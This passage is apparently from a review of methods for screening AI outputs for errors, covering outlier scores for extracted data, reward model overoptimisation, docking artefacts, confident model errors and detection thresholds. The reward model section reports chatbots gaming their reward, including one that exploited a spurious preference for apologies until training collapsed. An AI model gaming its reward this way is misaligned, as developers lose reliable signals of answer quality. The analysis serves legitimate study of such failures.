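If an extracted strength is 3,000 megapascals and a peer's is 600, dividing the difference by the typical range of 1,900 gives a deviation of 1.26. But Xie and colleagues define the range as the observed maximum minus the observed minimum. If the observations include the wrong value of 3,000, it becomes the maximum, which increases the range to 2,900 and reduces the deviation to 0.83.

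Another paper's error can do far more damage. Suppose the model reads a strength in kilopascals and reports 600,000. The observed range becomes 599,900, and the deviation of the 3,000 drops to 0.004, less than that of most correct values before. The screen would then catch the 3,000 only if a reviewer corrected the 600,000 and ran it again. Iglewicz and Hoaglin list the range among the measures that a single value can ruin. Dividing by the MAD or by the width of the middle half would prevent this, but no divisor helps with an error that the whole group shares.

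The formula for the surprise score has a different problem. As printed, it is

$$S_p = \sum_{p'} w_v \cos(p,p') + w_e D_p$$

where $p$ is the paper in question, $p'$ runs over its neighbours, $\cos(p,p')$ is the similarity of the two embeddings, $D_p$ is the deviation, and $w_v$ and $w_e$ are weights. Xie and colleagues want a high score to mean that a paper closely resembles its peers and yet reports a very different result. The formula adds similarity to deviation, however, so having many close neighbours is enough to raise the score.

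If both weights are 1, a paper with ten neighbours at a similarity of 0.9, whose value agrees with theirs exactly, scores 9. A paper with four neighbours at a similarity of 0.6 and a deviation of 0.83 scores 3.23, or 5.72 if the program counts the deviation once for each neighbour. The expert would therefore read the paper that agrees with its neighbours first. Multiplying similarity by deviation would give that paper 0 and the other 1.99, which matches what Xie and colleagues describe in words. Their software may do something similar. Their tests might not have exposed the problem, because they built each field from clusters of similar papers. If all papers have about the same number of close neighbours, the similarity term adds about the same amount to every score.

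### What the tests measured

For the first test, Xie and colleagues generated 168 synthetic papers, 28 in each of six fields, which resembled real papers but had different results. They corrupted a quarter of the papers with values three to five times outside the normal range. The screen flagged 53 papers, of which 42 were corrupted, a precision of 79.2%. A quarter of 168 is 42, so the screen seems to have found every corrupted paper. It raised 11 false alarms among the other 126, a rate of 8.7%.

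The second test used 200 computer science papers, 50 of them corrupted, and the screen flagged 49 of the corrupted ones. Xie and colleagues report this as 98% precision, including in their abstract, but the share of corrupted papers flagged is recall. Precision also depends on how many of the 150 sound papers the screen flagged, which they do not report. If the false alarm rate was the same as in the first test, the screen flagged about 13 sound papers, and its precision was about 79% (49 out of 62).

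The error also affects the comparison with other methods. Asking GPT-4 directly whether a paper's value was suspicious gave an average precision of 55.9% over the six fields. Asking it to reason in steps gave 66.9%, and Peer Context Outlier Detection gave 88.7%. The 88.7% mixes recall with precision because its figure for computer science is the 98% recall from the second test.

The tests did not compare the method with a simpler range check, which rejects any value outside the field's normal range. A range check would have caught every planted error without embeddings or peers. Normal accuracies in the computer science papers, for example, ran from 70% to 95%, and three times the upper limit is 285%, which is impossible for an accuracy. Peers should help with a value that is normal for the field but wrong for its kind, such as a strength of 1,500 megapascals for an alloy whose close relatives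 have 300 to 500. The tests contained no such errors, so they do not show whether comparing a paper with its peers adds anything to a range check.

Real extraction errors are often smaller than the planted ones. A model may report the control group's result instead of the treated group's, or turn 560 into 650. With a range of 1,900, the second mistake has a deviation of 0.05. Confusing kilopascals with megapascals produces errors as gross as the planted ones, but Xie and colleagues have not counted how many of a model's actual mistakes are of this kind. Their recall figures therefore apply only to gross errors.

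Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot yet tell an error from a legitimate difference in experimental technique, since both produce a large deviation. They attribute the 66.7% precision in physics to this problem, and they expect poor results when peer groups are small, sparse or mixed. They recommend using the score to rank papers for human review and advise against using it as an automatic filter.

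### Why the highest scores deserve suspicion

Many predicted values are ratings, and users often pick whatever is rated highest, such as the best of a hundred drafts, the applicant with the top grade or the molecule with the best predicted effect. They then act on an unusually high rating instead of checking it, although it is more likely than a middling one to be a large overestimate.

Suppose that a score $S$ is the sum of a true quality $T$ and an error $E$, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. The expected truth behind a score of $s$ is

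$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s.$$

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. The errors average zero over all outputs, but an output is much more likely to reach 4 when its error is positive. Likewise, a score of −4 at the bottom of the list implies an expected true value of −2.

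If the errors are normally distributed, the user can discount the score. The expected true value still rises with the score, so the top-ranked output remains the best choice. This no longer holds if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. A mixture of two normal distributions can imitate this effect. For example, the true value could have a standard deviation of 1, while the error has a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of cases and 10 in the remaining 1%.

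| Score | Expected truth, normal errors | Expected truth, 1% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Gross errors make almost no difference up to a score of 4. At a score of 6, they account for 91% of the outputs, and the expected true value is lower than at a score of 2. This is hard to predict from the average error size, which the rare gross errors raise only from 0.80 to 0.87.

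An upper threshold works well in this example. Flagging scores above 5 would send about 33 of every 10,000 outputs to review, and about 31 of those would come from the gross errors. Flagging scores below −5 as well would add about 33 more, mostly outputs that are better than they look.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers encounter the problem when they use a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to rate answers. They train the chatbot to produce answers with high ratings, and eventually the ratings go up while the answers get worse.

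Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this measurable by using one fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models as imperfect copies of it and optimised a chatbot against the copies. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which is how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The fixed model's rating of the answers at first rose in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ and then fell.

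Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the turning point depends on the amount of data behind the ratings. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had a reward model with 70 billion parameters judge up to 300,000 pairs of them. From these judgements they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also proved an upper limit for a simplified setting in which the true quality of the answers is normally distributed. The gain over the original chatbot cannot exceed

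$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. More data raise it very slowly. If $p$ is left aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to picking the best of many normally distributed values with noisy feedback, which is very close to the model of truth plus error.

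Several other recent papers trace the problem to the highest scores. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), over-optimisation comes mainly from inaccurate scoring of the highest-rated answers. A reward model with this flaw can look acceptable while the chatbot stays close to its original behaviour, but the quality of the answers collapses as training moves the chatbot further from it. *CriticHack* (2026) found a similar problem in a model that rates robots from images. Its low average error hid failures on exactly the cases that optimisation made more common.

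*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high ratings to answers containing apologies. The chatbot in training kept exploiting this pattern, and the training run collapsed. Before training, an apology may have been a harmless quirk in a few answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such cases by splitting the rating into a true component and a spurious one. It constructs an example in which the rating looks predictive before training, but training lowers the share of acceptable answers.

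The errors of reward models may not be heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with heavy-tailed errors a chatbot can reach arbitrarily high ratings while being no more useful than before training, even if the developer penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the best chatbot become arbitrarily useful. When they tested actual reward models, the tails looked light, so the measured decline in quality does not require heavy-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

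Errors in the rating should cause fewer problems for a screen that only reads finished outputs than for a training run. Training reinforces outputs that the rating wrongly scores highly, so the model produces more of them, while an ordinary model's mistakes aren't shaped by the screen. The evidence applies more directly when an operator generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, or uses a model trained by its developer on a similar rating. In both cases it would make sense for a person to review outputs with exceptionally high ratings as well as those with exceptionally low ones.

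### Virtual drug screens

Drug researchers have tested the top of such rankings in the laboratory. In a virtual screen, a docking program fits computer models of molecules into the pocket of a protein and estimates how well each would bind. Chemists then synthesise at most a few hundred of the best-scoring molecules. The number of candidates has grown from 3.5 million molecules in stock to billions that suppliers can make on demand.

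Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, examined how the top-scoring molecules change as libraries grow. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of increasing size from the results. The scores of the top 5,000 improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size. The single best score improved faster, but the molecules responsible did not fit the protein unusually well. They scored highly because of errors in the program, such as overlooking the strain of bending a molecule into an impossible shape or using the wrong electric charges. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, over 98 of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such artefacts had almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

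They explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a flaw in the scoring sends one molecule in 100,000 to the top of the ranking. A library of a million molecules contains 10 of these, which fill 10 of the top 100 places. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill all 100. The scoring method and its error rate are the same in both cases.

The artefacts are also hard to remove in advance because they are rare. Researchers usually test a docking program on a small set of known molecules before a large screen, and a flaw that affects one molecule in 100,000 will probably not show up in that test. The flaws also differ from one protein to the next. Lyu and colleagues therefore propose choosing molecules from further down the list as well as from the very top, which requires no knowledge of the flaws. In a large library, hundreds of thousands of molecules can have scores good enough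 to make binding about equally likely, so a chemist loses little by doing this. In simulations, the team took 20 molecules from each of five bands, ranging from ranks 1 to 100 to ranks 100,001 to 1,000,000. In the largest libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

Another remedy is to check the results with a second method that has different flaws. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that rescoring the top-ranked molecules with more detailed physical calculations moved non-binding molecules down the list for nine proteins and left the true binders relatively unaffected. Practical Fragments (2024), a drug discovery blog, describes these artefacts as molecules that look like the best candidates but prove completely inactive in tests.

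A second scoring method helps only if it differs enough from the first. In *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets*, the docking score favoured large molecules against every bacterial protein tested, and the same few large drugs topped lists that should have had little in common. Known antibiotics such as trimethoprim ranked in the middle. A simulation of whether each molecule stays in place also failed to identify the drugs known to work, but the persistence of particular hydrogen bonds separated them from the false hits at three of four proteins.

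High docking scores can still be informative. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme, in which 1,521 were then tested in the laboratory. The share that worked was twice as high as in an earlier screen of 99 million, and the molecules were more potent, but the earlier screen had tested only 44, so the factor of two is uncertain. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also found that the share of working molecules rose as scores improved, again with a small comparison group of 34. These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues if artefacts are concentrated in a small fraction of scores at the very top and the scores below remain informative, as in the example with 1% gross errors.

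### When the outlier is a discovery

An obvious objection is that important discoveries are outliers too. The first material of a new kind will be stronger than all its peers, and NASA's flagged readings over Antarctica were correct. A screen that treats unusual values as mistakes would therefore seem to work against the results readers most want to find.

The harm from flagging a genuine result depends on what happens after the flag. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model extracts 10,000 values, that 100 of them are grossly wrong, and that 10 papers report genuine results just as far from their peers. If an expert reviews all 110 flagged values, they can correct the 100 errors and read the 10 papers with remarkable results. If a program automatically deletes the flagged values, those 10 results are lost. Replacing them with the peer average would be worse, because the data would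 then show an agreement between studies that does not exist.

An expert can check an extracted value quickly by comparing it with the number in the paper. If the paper really reports 3,000 megapascals, the extraction is correct and the value stays. The paper's own measurement could still be wrong, and the flag may be useful for prompting someone to check it. A docking score can't be checked against a document. Someone has to make the molecule and test it, so each false alarm wastes far more effort, and so does each artefact that nobody flagged.

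Better comparison groups would reduce the conflict. Xie and colleagues suggest taking experimental conditions into account when calculating the deviation, so that a strength measured at a very low temperature would be compared only with other low-temperature results. They also think dates could help separate real advances from extraction errors, presumably because later papers would report values similar to a real advance but not to a misread number. Neither idea helps much with the first paper of its kind, because there are no comparable results yet.

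Iglewicz and Hoaglin regard an outlier as a reason to look for a cause, and they quote a reviewer who called outliers "sometimes gems". In one of their examples, 19 of 20 measurements lie close to 7.5 and the other is 17.64. Investigating the outlier reveals that a wrongly set instrument produced it and three other values that had looked entirely normal. An extraction screen can work the same way if the expert who finds one value in the wrong unit then searches the other papers for the same mistake.

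They advise analysts to record every outlier with any cause they find, and to correct or exclude only clear errors. A value without a clear explanation should stay in the analysis even if it looks wrong. If the cause is only partly known, the analyst can run the calculation with and without the value to see whether the conclusion changes.

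## The view that the worst errors do not look unusual

Three of the four bad readings from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's wrongly set instrument looked normal. Sceptics of outlier screens think a language model's most harmful errors also look normal, with a confident model, a plausible answer and no unusual score. They rely on experiments with confident errors and on a theorem about what a detector can learn from correct examples.

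### An error repeated ten times

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer every time. All ten answers fall into one meaning group, so the semantic entropy is $-1 \cdot \ln 1$, or 0. A correct answer that the model repeats ten times also scores 0. Because 0 is the lowest possible score, any threshold low enough to flag the error would flag every output. Sampling a hundred answers instead of ten would not help if the model never varies.

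*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors of this kind, in which all fifteen sampled answers agree with the model's standard answer and are wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on the other errors in the 2025 study. The AUROC would fall below 0.50 if every such error scored exactly 0, because each would tie with the correct answers that also scored 0 and look less suspicious than the rest. With ties counted as half, the AUROC would be half the share of correct answers that scored 0, so 0.46 would correspond to a share of 92%.

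Larger models made these errors at least as often as smaller ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* compared four detection methods, including semantic entropy, and all four did clearly worse on these errors.

A second model from another company might expose an error by disagreeing with the first, but the two models share some confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes difficult science questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong option, and each model's repeated answers largely agreed. The evidence is thin because one comparison had only 12 such questions and the overlap was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, all four models tested chose D, but the key had B.

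### Errors on questions that the model can answer

A model may repeat an error because it learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) excluded such cases and looked for confident errors on questions that the model can answer correctly. They tested open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on the general-knowledge question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

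The researchers first put each question to the model six times and kept it only if all six answers were correct. Then they asked it again after a different introduction. In one version, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob were preparing for a test, and the text contained deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model now answered wrongly, they counted this as an error made despite knowing the answer. They discarded doubtful cases, such as synonyms of the correct answer, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors.

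They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. An error counted as confident if it lay on the confident side of the threshold

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(\text{errors with confidence above } t + \text{correct answers with confidence below } t\big).$$

The confidence threshold is the one that separates errors from correct answers with the fewest misclassifications. Simhi and colleagues calculated it from equal numbers of each. With the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as confident, so their choice made their thesis harder to support.

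Between 10% and 40% of the errors were confident. Training a model to follow instructions, as developers do for chatbots, made its errors more confident. About a fifth of errors had a probability of 0.5 or more in the basic Mistral model, and 0.9 or more in the instruction-tuned version. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was no less confident in its errors than the 9-billion one.

Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under the two introductions. For Llama on TriviaQA, with probability as the measure, 27% of the questions in either set of errors appeared in both, against 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. This overlap suggests that the confident errors are not just chance extremes of a noisy score, which should fall on different questions each time.

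The introductions were rather artificial, so Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *HACK* with 56 prompts closer to everyday use. They found that 9% to 43% of the errors were confident. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause a model to get a question wrong that it could otherwise answer correctly. For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate answers.

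The percentages sound alarming partly because they are shares of a small number of errors. With the everyday prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers to 9.2% of the Natural Questions items it could answer correctly, and 39.6% of those errors had a high probability. That is about 3.6% of the questions it could answer. The same calculation gives 0.9% on TriviaQA. Most errors also occurred on questions the model could not answer. Of every 100 TriviaQA questions, Llama answered about 66 correctly in all six attempts and about 31 in none. Errors despite knowledge affected 5.2% of the 66, or between three and four questions, so they were roughly a tenth of all its errors. Neither study measured how many of the other nine tenths were confident.

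The result also depends on how confidence is measured. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the share of confident errors was 39.6% by probability but 20.0% by semantic entropy. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same dependence in newer models, which made many very confident errors on competition mathematics by one measure and on legal questions by another.

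### Whether reasoning helps

The leading models now write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. This makes their answers correct more often, but it could also increase their confidence in the mistakes that remain.

Researchers usually judge confidence by its calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases in which it claims to be 80% sure. The expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy,

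$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ the total.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with six chat models, all released in 2024 or 2025. In one test, each model was given a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. The average calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Calibration also depended on the task's difficulty. On the hardest version, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right.

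This comparison favours reasoning, but it can't isolate its effect, because the chat group included small and older models. Althoubi used a model family, Qwen3, in which the user can switch reasoning on or off while the weights stay the same. Each version answered each question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question coincide,

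$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If six of the eight answers are wrong and five of those agree, $C$ is $(5 \times 4)/(6 \times 5)$, or 0.67. If all six differ, it is 0.

| Chance that two wrong answers coincide | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
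| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

When models used reasoning, their wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. A reasoning model fails on fewer and harder questions, which might have explained the difference, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions that both versions often got wrong. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that the model got wrong more than half the time, from an average of 37% to 14%. It therefore left fewer errors, but comparing repeated answers was less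 likely to reveal the ones that remained.

Token probabilities were even less dependable. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but of error with reasoning on, so a screen calibrated in one mode would have flagged the wrong outputs in the other.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar split in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made token probabilities less well calibrated in most tests but improved the calibration of agreement among repeated answers in all sixteen. This is compatible with Althoubi's result because calibration averages over all answers. If a model is right more often, the answers it repeats are more often correct, even though it also repeats its remaining errors.

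Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning could raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy on questions designed to trap them. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated its chances of being right on logic problems less accurately after answering them than before.

### Stated confidence in recent models

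Asking a model how sure it is gives a simple confidence score. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, did this with the flagship models of six companies. He wrote 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents and ran each three times. In the harder condition, the relevant documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones. The models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, and 120 of these (72%) had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. However, the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, and a provisional correction lowered the share to about 50%.

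The averages do not show the large difference between models. The following result uses Sánchez's data for the harder condition, under the original grading, and assumes that an operator flags every answer with a stated confidence below 90.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 4 of 26 (15%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Correct answers flagged | 1 of 97 (1%) | 23 of 95 (24%) |

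GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for almost everything, so its stated confidence was barely usable as a screen. Fable 5's was more useful but raised many false alarms. Another score might work better for both models, but Sánchez did not test one.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) also relied on stated confidence. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of all legal cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models' stated confidence is usually somewhat lower when they are wrong, but often still high. The score is therefore somewhat informative, but the operator needs a threshold fitted to each model, because 90 can be low for one model and high for another.

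### A theorem about learning from correct examples

The sceptics' second argument is about what a detector can learn in principle. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) connects hallucination detection with identifying a language in the limit, a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967.

A language here is a set, such as the set of all true statements. A learner has a numbered list of candidate languages, one of which is the real one. An adversary shows the learner members of the real language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses which language is the real one. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, though it does not have to detect when it has reached that point.

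The detection version adds a model, represented by the set of all statements it can produce. The detector receives true statements and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It must settle on the right verdict about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

An invented archive shows how this can fail. Its documents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either up to some last number or without end. For any number, the model outputs that the document exists, so it hallucinates if the archive has a last document and doesn't if the archive is endless. The adversary shows the detector the number 1 over and over. This would be a legitimate sequence if the archive held only document 1, so the detector must eventually return "hallucinates". The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector returns "hallucinates" again, then moves on to 3, and continues this way. Every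 number eventually appears, so the archive is endless and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector returns "hallucinates" infinitely many times. If the detector instead stops returning "hallucinates" while the adversary is repeating some number, it is wrong about the archive that ends at that number.

The general theorem is that a detector exists for a collection of candidate languages if and only if a learner can identify the languages in that collection. Given such a learner, the detector can use it to identify the true language, then check more and more statements for any that the model produces but the language does not contain.

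For the other direction, suppose a detector exists and the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. The real language is the even numbers. Once 2 appears, it rules out the multiples of 3, of 4 and of everything larger. No example can rule out the multiples of 1, because that set contains every number the adversary could show. The learner therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually marks the multiples of 1 as hallucinating, since they include odd numbers such as 3, and clears the even numbers. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples and passes the detector.

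A detector does exist for these multiples, although Karbasi and colleagues present them as a collection without one. Once 2 has appeared, the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far is 2 and never changes, so a learner can identify the language without a detector. The theorem doesn't depend on this example, and the archive is a real case of failure. Dana Angluin established in 1980 which collections a learner can identify, and there are few of them.

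Requiring the adversary to also show false statements, marked as false, makes detection possible for every countable collection, meaning one that can be written as a numbered list. The detector checks whether the model would produce any statement marked as false. If an archive has only three documents, "4, false" eventually appears, and because the model would claim document 4, the detector flags it as hallucinating. If the archive is endless, no such label appears and the model is never flagged.

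### How far the theorem reaches

A practical screen has an easier task than the detector in the theorem. The detector must decide whether a model ever produces a falsehood, which existing chatbots are already known to do. A screen has to pick out the outputs that are probably false, and it can be useful even if it misses some. The theorem covers the worst case over unlimited time and sets no bound on average recall or the false alarm rate, so a screen that catches 80% of errors would not contradict it. The detector also learns only which statements the model can produce, whereas a confidence screen uses probabilities or how often an answer recurs.

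Some of the theorem's simplifications make the negative result stronger. Detection fails for most collections even though Karbasi and colleagues assume that the examples contain no mistakes, every statement is clearly true or false, and computing power is unlimited.

Operators sometimes set a threshold using correct outputs alone, for instance at the entropy that only 5% of them exceed. Karbasi and colleagues do not discuss such thresholds, so we can only infer whether their impossibility result covers this screen. Strictly it does not, because the screen measures only how unusual an output is among correct ones, not whether it is true. But the screen has the same weakness as the detector they show to be impossible, because correct outputs don't reveal how a model behaves when it is wrong. Suppose two models' correct answers have identical entropies, but when wrong, one gives widely varying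 answers and the other repeats the same answer every time. The same threshold would catch all of the first model's errors and none of the second's. The operator could not tell from correct outputs which model is in use, but could tell from a modest number of labelled errors.

### Detectors trained on labelled errors

The theorem's positive half suggests a reply to the sceptics: train a detector on both correct and hallucinated outputs. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) built such a detector, InnerExpert, for mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the strongest openly available models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for every token.

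InnerExpert records how the model handles each token as it writes. One signal is the entropy of the weights that the router gives to the experts, calculated with the same formula as semantic entropy. With two experts, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 98 to 2 gives 0.10. Other signals measure how similar the chosen experts' outputs are and how evenly the model has used its experts so far. A small classifier combines these with more common measures of the model's internal state and attention to estimate the probability that each token is hallucinated. The highest token probability is the answer's score.

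To get labels, Fonseca and colleagues had the model answer each of a set of news questions from 2024 and 2025 twice, once with reference evidence and once without. A second model, GLM-5.1, compared the answers with the evidence and marked the false passages. This saves the cost of human annotators, but the classifier also learns from the second model's mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem assumes correct labels, and they leave open whether it holds when some are wrong.

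Fonseca and colleagues tested InnerExpert on five sets of questions with two mixture-of-experts models, and report that it outperformed earlier detectors. Its AUROC was up to 0.91 for whole answers and up to 0.76 for single tokens, so it is much better at finding a bad answer than at locating the false words in it. It works from a single answer but requires access to the model's internal state.

These results do not yet answer the sceptics, because the test largely excluded errors that the model learned from its training data. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that internal signals show little uncertainty when a model repeats such errors. They reduced this problem by testing on questions about events after the model's training, where wrong answers are mostly invented. This makes the test a cleaner measure of how well the signals detect invented answers.

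The follow-up study by Simhi and colleagues addresses this view more directly. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal states during correct answers and errors despite knowledge. Methods based on confidence detected errors well in general but did much worse on confident errors, while the probes' performance dropped only slightly. Raising the share of confident errors in the training examples to 65% improved the results further. Some errors that look normal in the output probabilities can therefore be detected from the model's internal states. *Too Consistent to Detect* likewise reports better detection of repeated errors with a probe that spans two models, though neither method caught every error.

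### What happens on new material

A trained detector may recognize little beyond the kinds of errors in its training set. Probes from the Simhi follow-up still worked well when the prompt style changed, losing less than five percentage points for Llama on TriviaQA, but the questions came from the same collection. InnerExpert was tested on questions from a later period. The difference would be much larger if a firm trained a detector on news questions and then applied it to contracts.

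The evidence on whether trained methods carry over to new sets of questions is discouraging. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues compared with semantic entropy lost accuracy when the questions came from a different collection. Althoubi trained a combination of six confidence signals on one set of mathematics problems, then used it to choose among a model's repeated answers on four other sets. It brought no gain on those sets, but this is only indirect evidence about screens because the test involved choosing answers rather than flagging them.

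The theorem gives no reason to expect a detector to work on a new subject, because the detector in its positive half does not generalise. That detector amounts to a growing list of known falsehoods, and it succeeds because every false statement eventually appears on the list. An operator has a finite number of labels, which will not cover most statements about a new subject. A cautious operator would label some errors from the new material and test the detector on them before relying on it.

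### What would settle the dispute

Both sides can accept all of these findings and still disagree about what share of the serious errors that current models make in real use are confident, because nobody has measured that share well. Simhi and colleagues studied small models from 2024 and looked only at errors on questions the models could answer. Sánchez tested flagship models, but on 41 synthetic questions and with stated confidence as the only score. Neither study considered how serious an error would be.

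A screen can catch most errors and still prevent little of the damage if the errors it misses are the most expensive. In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors, and a screen catches the 90 that have low confidence. If each of those would have cost €10 and each of the 10 confident errors costs €1,000, the screen has a recall of 90% but prevents only €900 of €10,900 in damage, or 8%. If the low-confidence errors would have cost €1,000 each and the confident ones cost €10, it prevents 99.9%.

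To measure the share, a firm would have to check a random sample of all its outputs, including those that no screen flagged, and record the confidence scores and likely damage for each error. The sample must be large. If 5% of outputs are wrong and 30% of the errors are confident, 1,000 checked outputs contain about 50 errors, 15 of them confident, and the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reviewers' verdicts on flagged outputs are easier to collect, but they can't replace the random sample because they leave out the errors in dispute, which the screen never sends to a reviewer.

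## What a threshold can promise

Even a good score needs a threshold, which sets how suspicious an output must look before the screen flags it. The operator can choose the threshold to hold one of three quantities at a chosen level: the reviewers' workload, the share of correct outputs that the screen flags, or the share of errors among unflagged outputs. One threshold cannot control all three, because the operator does not control how many outputs are wrong.

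### Percentiles and tuned cut-offs

The simplest threshold is a percentile. An operator with 1,000 outputs a day and enough reviewers for 50 can flag the 5% with the highest scores. The workload then stays the same however many errors there are. On a day with 20 errors, a perfect score would put all of them in the top 50, along with 30 correct outputs. On a day with 200 errors, even a perfect score would catch only 50 (25%), and the reviewers would notice only that more of their flags were justified. The operator could instead keep last month's 95th percentile as a fixed cut-off. The workload could then change, but a jump from 5% to 15% flagged would at least show that the scores had shifted.

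A percentile cut-off doesn't take into account which past outputs were wrong. An operator with labelled outputs can use them to tune the cut-off, for instance by choosing the loosest one at which no more than 10% of the accepted outputs were wrong. However, a cut-off that only just meets this target on the labelled data may do so by chance.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often such a cut-off fails. They had language models judge which of two summaries people would prefer, and used 500 comparisons with human labels to tune a confidence threshold. The threshold was meant to ensure that accepted verdicts matched the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, GPT-4 met that target on new comparisons in only 47.5% of splits. Accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9, as if the score were a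 true probability, met the target in 42.0%.

### Conformal p-values

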